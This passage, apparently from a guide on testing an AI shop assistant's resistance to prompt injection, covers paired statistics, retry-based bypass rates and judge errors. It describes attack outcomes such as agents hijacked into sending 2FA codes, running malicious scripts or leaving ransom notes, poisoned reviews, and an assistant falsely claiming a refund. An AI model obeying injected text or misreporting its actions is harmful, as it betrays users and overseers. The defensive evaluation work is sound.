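Instructions meant as safeguards can backfire, so attacks that failed before a change may succeed after it. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about past events, each with a passage that asserted a planted false answer. One prompt told the model to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. When that prompt replaced a neutral one, OpenAI's o4-mini newly adopted the false answer on 976 questions and stopped adopting it on 6. The prompt also ranked the passage above the model's own knowledge, which seems to have caused the harm. This was a test of factual answers, but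 the passages closely resemble the planted reviews that worry the shop.

The exact test is a little too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and preferred one called mid-*p*, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.016 in case A and 0.09 in case B. With seven attacks fixed and one newly broken, the exact *p* is 0.07 and the mid-*p* is 0.04, so a tester who picks the version after seeing the results can decide whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Large samples don't remove the problem. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports two leaderboard models that differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The exact *p* is 0.054, and the usual approximation gives 0.049.

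### How large the improvement is

A *p*-value gives no idea of the size of the change, so the developer also needs an interval. The difference between the scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its paired standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This comes to 5.6 points in case A and 8.3 in case B, compared with 9.2 for unrelated tests. With so few attacks, it's worth adding half an attack to each of the four cells as a small correction before calculating. The 95% interval for the rise is then 3 to 26 points in case A and −2 to 31 in case B. Even in case A, where the developer has good evidence of an improvement, its size could be anything from trivial to very large.

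*ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection in LLM agents, reports its attack results with both an exact McNemar test and a paired interval. Many publications give only the two totals, so readers can't calculate either. Beyer and colleagues had this problem when they checked a claim that OpenAI's o1 refuses fewer harmless requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From a published chart, they estimated that o1 responded properly to 232 of 250 such requests and Claude to 222. Treating these as unrelated samples, they got *p* = 0.12. In a paired test, the same totals could be strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how much the two models' failures overlapped. If o1 handled every request that Claude handled, plus ten more, the exact McNemar *p* is 0.002. If the models never failed on the same request, 28 discordant pairs favor o1 and 18 favor Claude, and *p* is nearly 0.2.

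### How many attacks a comparison needs

A tester can work out beforehand how many attacks would probably reveal an improvement of a given size. By convention, "probably" means 80% of the time (this is the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version faces its own independent set of attacks, and the true scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each set needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

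where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. To detect a rise from 80% to 90%, that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01, or about 200 attacks per version and 400 altogether.

A paired test uses the variance of the difference on a single attack in place of the term in square brackets. If *f* is the share of all attacks that only the new prompt blocks, and *g* the share that only the old prompt blocks, that variance is *f* + *g* − (*f* − *g*)². Detecting the same rise from 80% to 90% can then take fewer attacks, depending on *g*.

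| Fixed | Newly broken | Attacks needed, each run on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | about 70 |
| 12% | 2% | about 100 |
| 15% | 5% | about 150 |
| 18% | 8% | about 200 |

The bottom row is what happens when an attack's result under one prompt has no connection with its result under the other. Pairing then saves no responses, although the tester still has only 200 attacks to write instead of 400. (These figures rest on a normal approximation, and the exact test needs somewhat more.)

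Kotawala compared five open-weight models, two at a time, on four tests of ability. In all 40 comparisons, the paired formula needed fewer questions than the unpaired one, by a factor between 1.33 and 5.39, with a median of 2.15. None of these tests was an attack battery. Two versions of one application should resemble each other more than two different models do, which would make the reduction larger, but random responses or a drastic rewrite could make it smaller.

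Two mistakes in these calculations are easy to make. Some standard power calculators return a number for each of two independent groups, and a user may try to adjust it for pairing by multiplying by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that with three of five common formulas and tools this gives half the right answer, for example 515 questions where the comparison needs 1,028. The other mistake is in a worked example by Miller, who arrives at 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Under his assumptions the paired variance is 1/12 and not 1/9, so the answer should be about 730. His general formula is right. (It is also a paired formula, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.)

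The shop's battery of 40 attacks looks small by these standards. If the new prompt blocks five attacks that used to succeed and lets no new ones through, the exact test gives *p* = 0.06, so it needs at least six to reach significance. Even if the new prompt lets no new attacks through, it has to fix about 19% of all attacks for a test with 40 to have an 80% chance of showing six or more fixes. A true improvement of 10 points would usually go undetected.

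Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the variation between easy and hard attacks, so randomness in the responses makes up more of what remains, and averaging over runs reduces it. For models that solve about half the problems in a 164-problem coding test, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at about 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired scores, and 2 to 4 for paired scores averaged over many runs. Whether attack batteries behave similarly is unknown.

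Related attacks are as much of a problem when comparing two scores as they are for a single score, because one new sentence in the system prompt may stop every attack built from the same template. If the six fixed attacks in case A all share a template, the developer may have fixed only one weakness, and the *p* of 0.03 is meaningless. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, detecting a gap of 6.6 points seemed to require only 432 questions. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, and accounting for that raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the test contained.

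The remedy is to treat each group of related attacks as the unit of analysis. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) does this when comparing prompts for detecting doctored face photographs. One prompt beat another on 61 image pairs and lost on none, but each person contributed three pairs, so the main analysis resamples people rather than individual pairs. The winning prompt missed fewer attacks for 37 of the 40 people and tied for the other three, so the result didn't depend on a few faces.

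### Rerunning only the attacks that got through

After rewriting the prompt, the developer needs to rerun all 40 attacks to compare the two scores, because some of the 28 that failed the first time may now get through. Rerunning only the 12 that succeeded would save money but miss any new bypasses.

Suppose that 16 of the 40 attacks never work on this assistant and that the other 24 work half the time. In the first run, about 12 of the 24 get through, and the score is 28 out of 40. Now suppose the rewrite has no effect. If the developer reruns only the 12 successful attacks, about half of them, 6, fail this time. The developer counts these 6 as fixed and reports a new score of 34 out of 40. No attack can count as newly broken, since the developer didn't rerun any that had failed. The result looks exactly like case A, with *p* = 0.03, even though the new prompt is no better than the old one.

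In a full rerun, about 6 of the 12 attacks that failed by luck the first time would have got through, and the score would have stayed near 28.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Attacks succeed partly because they are strong and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If *q* is an attack's chance of success, the average chance among the attacks that succeeded in the first run is *E*[*q*²]/*E*[*q*]. This is higher than the average over the whole battery but lower than 100% unless each attack either always works or always fails. The effect is therefore smaller for an assistant with little randomness in its responses.

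The same problem occurs in medicine. As *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains, people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have felt better soon afterwards anyway. Similarly, if the shop rewrites its prompt only after an unusually bad score, the next score will probably be higher whatever the developer wrote, even if the shop reruns the whole battery. Medicine addresses this with a control group, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests looking at periods with no intervention or at people who didn't receive one. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, the shop can easily run the old prompt again alongside the new one.

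### Writing the prompt for the test

Developers usually read the successful attacks before rewriting the prompt, and they should. But if they add a rule against each one and rerun the same set of attacks, the new score mostly shows whether they blocked attacks they had already read.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters, using records of players who attacked one another's defences with prompt injections. After a player revised a breached defence, success fell by an estimated 47.4 points for the exact text that had breached it, 37.8 points for a family of closely similar texts, and 16.5 points for a looser family. A shop that scored its new prompt on the attacks it had just read would see a drop of about 47 points, while the drop for attacks with new wording would be closer to 16. It could be smaller still, since the looser family presumably includes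 the original text. Contest players aren't shop developers, so the numbers won't carry over exactly, but the drop will surely still be smaller for new wording.

To prevent the same problem in model training, Beyer and colleagues want datasets to have separate parts for training and evaluation. They also propose that dataset makers regularly release new held-out attacks, perhaps every quarter.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

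A developer can reasonably choose a prompt by testing ten and keeping the one with the highest score, but that score is a bad estimate of how good the prompt is.

Suppose all ten prompts have a true robustness of 80%, and each faces 30 attacks. If the results are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 90%, and there's a 73% chance that at least one prompt scores 90% or more. The developer hasn't found a better prompt, since all ten are equally good. When all ten face the same attacks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the best score tends to exceed the others by less. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score averages about 88%.

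In a preregistered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the system kept the best if it beat the current one on a small set of test items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 other items. With 16 items for selection, the score on those items was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. The tasks were to sort questions, sort banking enquiries and solve maths problems, so this too is evidence from tests of ability.

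After the first round, most of the rewrites made the instruction worse. This makes the bias larger, because a harmful change can only appear better by luck. Suppose a new system prompt is truly 8 points worse than the old one and the standard error of the comparison is also 8 points. The new prompt will appear better about 16% of the time, and when it does, the comparison will overstate its effect by about 12 points on average. So the bias exists even if the developer writes just one new prompt, as long as they report only successes.

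McNemar's test doesn't solve this problem. Its error rate holds for one prompt, chosen beforehand and tested on attacks that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several prompts or reusing the items from round to round breaks that guarantee. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons the threshold becomes 0.5%, and a new prompt would have to block nine attacks that got past the old one while letting through none that the old one blocked. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing evaluation scores, applies less severe corrections across every comparison, including any the user would rather leave out. Such corrections reduce false alarms, but the winner's score is still too high.

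Testing on fresh items solves that problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends freezing the shortlist when the search ends and estimating performance on separate items. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in the selection. This removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried stricter acceptance rules than "keep the best", including a McNemar test, but these didn't lead to better instructions over whole runs. A developer can therefore search as much as time allows, provided the reported score comes from attacks not used in the search.

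### What has to stay the same

A comparison of two prompts is only about the prompts if nothing else changed between the runs. These are the things to hold fixed:

- the model version, by its dated name if the provider offers one, since some providers update the model behind a general name
- the temperature and other sampling settings, at the values that customers get
- the tools the assistant can use and the documents it can retrieve
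- any filters on incoming and outgoing messages, including the provider's own
- the judge, including its model version and instructions
- the number of attempts per attack, and the treatment of runs without a verdict
- the attacks themselves, which means saving a copy if the tool adapts them to the system prompt

Small technical choices can matter more than one would guess, as in the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B from the last section. Beyer and colleagues began with a reference set-up and changed one thing at a time. They used 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any version of the attack worked along the way.

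| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Another common template around the messages | 85% |
| First alternative setting in the attack software | 78% |
| Second alternative setting in the attack software | 73% |
| Model weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A competent researcher might use any of these set-ups. The 14-point spread among those with a system prompt is about as large as the rise the shop is trying to interpret. Part of the spread is probably due to chance. If five identical set-ups were each tested on their own 100 requests, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 10 points. Chance should account for less than that here because Beyer and colleagues used the same requests each time, but they don't give the paired counts that would show how much less. The drop to 47% is far too large to be due to chance.

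If the shop moves to a cheaper host in the week it rewrites its prompt, and the host stores the model's weights at lower precision, the score could rise by several points and the developer would probably credit the prompt. The choice of judge can affect the score just as much. When Beyer and colleagues tested whether o1 resists jailbreaks better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *p* was 0.004 with an automated judge's verdicts and 0.38 with human ones.

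### A procedure for testing a new prompt

1. Divide the battery before anyone edits the prompt. The developer reads and reruns one part freely, and nobody looks at the other part until the end. Attacks from the same template go into the same part, because a rule written against one will often stop the others. Once the held-out part has influenced a few decisions, it is no longer held out, and the shop needs new attacks.

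2. Run the old prompt twice on the first part, with nothing changed, and fill in the four cells. The discordant pairs are pure noise. With the 16 useless attacks and 24 even chances from earlier, an unchanged prompt would show about six attacks "fixed" and six "newly broken". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If the unchanged prompt shows a clear improvement over itself, something is wrong with the set-up.

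3. Write down the decision rule, along with the statistical method and the number of runs. The shop's rule might be to adopt the new prompt if the whole 95% interval for the rise is above zero and no newly broken attack exposes a customer's details. Some changes aim only to do no harm, such as shortening the prompt to save money. A large *p*-value isn't evidence of that, since a tiny test will nearly always produce one. The shop should set a tolerable loss in advance, say 3 points, and require the whole interval to lie above −3.

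4. Choose one new prompt, then run the old and new prompts on the held-out attacks in alternation, several times each. If all the old runs happen on Monday and all the new ones on Friday, anything the provider changed on Wednesday gets mixed up with the prompt. Alternation spreads such changes over both versions. Crossover trials in medicine give each patient both treatments for a similar reason, with a gap between them so that the effects of one don't carry over into the other, as *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* describes. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations needs the equivalent, a full reset before each attack.

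5. For each attack, average the runs under each prompt and take the difference. The mean of these differences estimates the improvement, and their spread gives the standard error. If the battery has templates, use a clustered standard error or resample whole templates.

6. Publish all four cells for the first round, together with the number of successes for each attack over all rounds. With one round, the report for case B would say that both prompts withstood 25 attacks and neither withstood 3, that the new prompt fixed 9 and newly broke 3, and that the score rose by 15 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 31 and an exact McNemar *p* of 0.15. The developer can then read the three newly broken conversations and see what the new wording let through.

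## One attempt or many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a single-attempt score isn't enough to tell how well an assistant resists repeated attempts. An assistant that resists 95% of single attempts may eventually be bypassed by almost every attacker who keeps trying, or by very few of them.

The one-attempt rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over scenarios. A scenario is one attacker's goal in one setting, such as getting a 50% discount through the shop's chat. The k-attempt rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two rates as different target quantities that can't be meaningfully compared, like two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another.

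### From one scenario to an average

For a single scenario, the arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 5% this comes to 40% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100.

A published average works in this formula only if every scenario has the same *p*. Here are three invented assistants with the same one-attempt rate.

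| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% in a tenth of the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, ten attempts are nearly always enough to break the weak scenarios, and further attempts have nothing left to break.

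The error always goes in the same direction. For *k* of 2 or more, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p* (its graph bends upwards), and the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function at the average. This is Jensen's inequality. The average chance that all *k* attempts fail is therefore at least (1 − p̄)ᵏ, where p̄ is the one-attempt rate, and so

$$\bar p \;\le\; k\text{-attempt rate} \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

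If the one-attempt rate is 5%, for example, the 100-attempt rate could be anything from 5% to 99%. It is 99% when all scenarios are equally hard, and 5% when each scenario either always breaks or never does.

In practice, attack success rates vary widely between scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LLM agents, has 21 scenarios, and its baseline test ran each one 50 times on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine. In three of those nine, no attack succeeded. Even those three may not be safe, because by the rule of three, zero successes in 50 runs is consistent with a per-attempt success probability *p* of up to 6%. At 6%, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

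### Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark

The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model shows the results as charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. The next table compares these rates with two simple models.

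| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| If *p* were 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| If *p* were 7.5% in 63% of scenarios and 0% in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The uniform model is about 5 points too high at 10 attempts and 36 points too high at 100. If every scenario had a *p* of 4.7%, nearly every one should have broken within 100 attempts, but more than a third had not. The third row fits far better. Its two groups are only illustrative, since many other distributions of *p* would fit three numbers about as well, but a large share of the scenarios must have had a *p* far below the average.

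That reading assumes the attempts in each scenario were independent draws from the same pool of attacks. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether they were, or whether Gray Swan repeated a single attack. Press accounts differ. The Decoder describes an attacker with 100 attempts, while ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* describes 100 attacks.

The chance of a bypass in ten attempts depends on how the tester chooses the attacks. Suppose the shop has ten attacks for its discount scenario, one of which always works and nine of which never do. The one-attempt rate is 10%. A tester who picks one attack at random and sends it ten times also has a 10% chance of success. The chance is 65% if the tester picks at random again before each attempt, and 100% if they send each attack once.

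The benchmark's design suggests that Gray Swan used a different attack for each attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) introduced the benchmark with 4,700 attacks on 44 scenarios, or about 107 each, and its charts count the scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 100 queries. That is just about enough for 100 different attacks per scenario. But the Opus 4.5 test used a subset of attacks chosen because they worked on many models, so this remains uncertain. If Gray Swan did repeat single attacks, the gap could come from differences between attacks as much as between scenarios.

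A k-attempt rate also needs many scenarios, no matter how many attempts are made at each. Making 100 attempts at each of 44 scenarios produces 4,400 responses but only 44 yes-or-no results. If those scenarios are a sample from a wider population, the 95% interval around a rate of 63% runs from about 48% to 76%.

Comparisons between models depend on *k* as well. Simon Willison's transcription of Anthropic's chart gives GPT-5.1 Thinking 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. At one attempt, attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 2.7 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5, and at 100 attempts 1.4 times as often. (All three models are now old. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5 on a newer benchmark.)

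A fix can lower one rate and leave the other where it was. Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks over 200 attempts, on tasks where the model operates a computer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, extra safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, while the 200-attempt rate went from 85.7% to 92.9%. The 200-attempt rates in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 scenarios and the rise is a single one, which could easily be luck. Still, 200 attempts were plenty with or without the safeguards. (The formula doesn't apply here, because an attacker who learns from failures has a *p* that changes from one attempt to the next.)

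A test with many attempts can still produce a success rate for individual attacks rather than a k-attempt rate. In Anthropic's browser test, the attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% reported for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards is the share of individual attacks that worked, out of those the model encountered. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.

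### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set a one-attempt rate beside a many-attempt rate. Huang and colleagues had tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for GCG, an established method. GCG got one response per request, taken at the end of its search for a wording. The new method got 392 responses per request, 8 at each of 49 model settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

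With 392 responses, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new method may well be better than GCG, but we can't conclude that from success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG tries 500 wordings while producing its final one, and the test would count it as successful if any of 392 of those wordings works.

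They then tested whether the settings mattered, using both Llama 2 7B and the 13B model. For each of 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 responses at each of 49 settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the 49-attempt rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average barely changed, but fewer requests failed on all 49 attempts. Moving up a row in the table of invented assistants has the same effect.

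The large jailbreak evaluation by Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline was only one response to the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts too, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

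The 83% is a poor guide to how safe any model is now, because Llama 2 dates from 2023, a temperature of 2.0 is far above what most products use, and a good number of the requests were harmless. The lesson is that a method given 50 attempts needs to be compared with a baseline that also gets 50. Otherwise, its apparent advantage may come entirely from the extra attempts.

### Five tasks, 25 times each

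The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured both rates on the same attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, an indirect injection tries to divert the agent from a legitimate task to a hostile one. CAISI looked at five hostile tasks:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
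- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them, and leaving a ransom note

The average success rate was 57% on one attempt. CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. (These were repeats of the same attack, so the ambiguity in Gray Swan's test doesn't arise.)

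Breaking 80% of the scenarios after 25 attempts is a surprisingly low result. If *p* had been 57% in every scenario, five attempts would have broken 99% of them. A scenario with a *p* of 10% has only a 7% chance of surviving 25 attempts, so for a fifth of the scenarios to survive on average, at least 14% must have had a *p* below 10%. Most of the extra attempts went to scenarios that had already broken or were very unlikely to break.

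In CAISI's breakdown by task, some tasks succeeded much more often than the average and others much less, and the rates for individual tasks changed considerably with repetition. The consequences varied just as much. The malicious script succeeded often and did serious damage, since whoever runs code on a user's machine can go on to other attacks. Stealing the files rarely worked on one attempt, but CAISI argues that the harm is large enough to take seriously even at a low rate. The averages of 57% and 80% don't show these differences between tasks.

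### Predicting many attempts from a few

A tester who has made *n* attempts at a scenario can estimate the rate for any smaller *k* without running anything new. If *c* of the attempts succeeded, a random selection of *k* of them contains at least one success with probability

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimated 5-attempt rate (the chance that at least one of 5 attempts succeeds) is 45%. Substituting the observed 10% success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ gives 41%. This shortcut underestimates the rate on average because of Jensen's inequality.

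Estimating the success rate for more than *n* attempts is harder, and the shortcut becomes much less accurate. If a request has a *p* of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The shortcut then sets *p* to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating the whole spread of *p* across requests instead of each *p* separately. They assume that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called *a* and *b*. Given its own *p*, each request succeeds or fails independently on every attempt. The share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over that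 distribution:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,dp=\frac{B(a,\,b+k)}{B(a,b)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

*B* and Γ are the beta and gamma functions, and the approximation holds for large *k*. The unbroken share is then roughly proportional to *k*⁻ᵃ, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles. This is much slower than with a single shared *p*, where the share shrinks by the same factor at every attempt. The decline slows because the easy requests break first and the rest are harder. A small *a* means that many requests have a *p* close to zero.

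The method has three steps. The tester makes *n* attempts at every request, finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then scales the unbroken share at *n* up to the larger number *k*:

$$\text{rate at } k = 1-(1-\text{rate at } n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{a}$$

In one of their test cases, an automated attack on GPT-4.1-mini broke 83.3% of the requests within 200 attempts, and the fitted *a* was 0.37. By the thousandth attempt, the unbroken 16.7% should shrink to (200/1000)^0.37, or 0.55, of its size. That leaves 9.2% unbroken, for a predicted rate of 90.8%. The actual rate was 92.6%.

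Feng and colleagues ran 12 such tests, combining three automated attackers, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to establish the true rates, then predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from a random sample of 100 per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In five of the 12 tests the true rate was above 98%, which leaves little room for error, but in the other seven the average error was still only 2.3 points and the largest was 6.

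In the same tests, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts it led by 92.6% to 75.2%, as scored by one of the judges. The ranking of two system prompts could also reverse with more attempts, if attacks on one succeed often in a few scenarios and attacks on the other succeed occasionally in many.

Small tests can be enough to fit the curve. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points for 10 attempts at each of 80 requests, 3.5 points for 20 attempts at each of 40 requests, and 3.4 points for 5 attempts at each of 159 requests.

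The assumptions are a bigger concern than the error. The Beta curve passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate, and two were too high. Feng and colleagues used no system prompts and no frontier models, so their results don't establish the same accuracy for a hardened application. Assuming independent attempts also excludes an attacker who learns from the last reply. The values of *a* and *b* are specific to one set of requests, one attacker and one judge, so they have to be fitted again for a new battery.

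The Beta curve also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests has a *p* of exactly zero, as a hard filter might ensure, so the rate levels off below 100%. A Beta curve that matches the reported Opus 4.5 rates at 1 and 100 attempts has an *a* of about 0.37 and a *b* of about 7.5. It gives 28% at 10 attempts, against a reported 33.6%, and predicts 84% at 1,000. The model with 37% of scenarios unbreakable fits the 10-attempt rate better and predicts 63% at 1,000 attempts or more. Three published rates aren't enough to choose between the two models, but the number of successes in each scenario would help.

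### Choosing the number of attempts

The right *k* depends on what a retry costs the attacker and on whether one success is enough.

The one-attempt rate is enough when harms add up across conversations. If a shop's AI assistant is rude to the customer in 0.5% of provoked conversations, 1,000 such conversations will include five rude ones on average, however much the rate varies across scenarios. For a leaked password or a stolen customer list, the k-attempt rate is the relevant measure because the attacker only has to succeed once.

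Planted text can increase both kinds of harm with little effort from the attacker. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. If the shop's assistant reads a poisoned review in 1,000 conversations, the attacker has made 1,000 attempts by writing one review, and a limit on messages per customer does not prevent this.

In a chat, a rate limit does slow the attacker down. But a limit of 10 messages an hour still allows 1,680 in a week, so it only justifies a small *k* if the attack has to succeed quickly. Account bans are more effective. Suppose the shop detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and closes the account at once. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

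$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

With *p* at 5% and *d* at 20%, an attacker has a 21% chance of getting through before being banned, whereas one with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. The protection depends on how hard it is to open another account. Someone with ten accounts has a 90% chance of getting through, so a shop that lets anyone chat without logging in should hardly count on bans. A bank that ties each account to a verified customer could reasonably test with a much smaller *k*.

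A tester who isn't sure which case applies can publish the number of attempts and successes for each scenario and state whether the attempts repeated one attack. Readers can then calculate the bypass rate for any *k* up to the number of attempts. They also need the judge's error rate, because a judge that occasionally marks a safe response as a bypass has more chances to do so as *k* grows.

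## Errors in deciding whether an attack got through

A judge can miss a real bypass, which makes the application look safer than it is, or count a failed attack as a bypass, which makes the application look less safe than it is. How often it makes each error depends on the kind of judge and the kind of failure it has to detect.

### What each kind of judge can detect

The simplest judge is an exact check for a definite trace of a successful attack. The shop can put an invented discount code in the system prompt and search every reply for it, or search the application's log for refunds that the assistant had no permission to issue. For refunds, the log is better evidence than the reply, since an assistant can say it issued a refund when it didn't.

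A keyword rule usually searches for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and counts any reply without one as a bypass. Because it checks only for these phrases, it counts a reply that apologises and then gives a customer's address as a successful defence.

A model judge is an LLM that reads the attack and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. Some are general models with written instructions, and others are smaller models trained on examples labelled by people. A model judge can recognise an insult or a paraphrased secret. But a judge trained to spot harmful content isn't trained to flag a polite offer of 40% off, so the shop has to include its 10% discount limit in the judge's instructions. People can judge all these cases if they know the rules, but they are slow and sometimes wrong.

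| Failure | Exact check | Refusal keywords | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply contains the planted code word for word | Yes | Unreliable | Usually | Yes |
| Reply gives the code away in altered form | No | Unreliable | Often | Usually |
| Assistant issues a forbidden refund | Yes, from the log | No | Only with the log | Only with the log |
| Assistant promises 40% off | Only in predictable wording | Unreliable | If it knows the limit | If they know the limit |
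| Assistant writes abuse about a neighbour | No | Unreliable | Usually | Yes |

The choice of judge can change both the measured success rate of an attack and the ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a string-matching rule put one jailbreak's success rate at 0% on every model, while another judge put it as high as 43% on GPT models. In a second study they cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the ranking, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

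### What errors do to the bypass rate

Two rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real bypasses that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defended attacks that it wrongly marks as bypasses. If the true bypass rate is α, then real bypasses make up a share α of all attacks and the judge catches TPR of them. Defended attacks make up the other 1 − α, and the judge wrongly marks FPR of those. On average, then,

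$$\text{measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the shop's true bypass rate is 10%, and its judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The judge correctly flags 9% of all attacks as bypasses and wrongly flags another 9%, so the measured rate is 18% and half of the reported bypasses are false positives. False positives matter more as an application gets more robust, because the judge has more failed attacks to misclassify.

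A comparison of two prompts suffers less, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. The FPR then cancels out of the difference:

$$\text{measured difference} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

The shop's judge would measure a true improvement of 10 points as only 8 points, but the direction would be right, as it will be for any judge whose TPR exceeds its FPR.

Comparisons between systems become more misleading when the judge's error rates differ from one system to the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true bypass rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures are enough to calculate the judge's error rates on each system.

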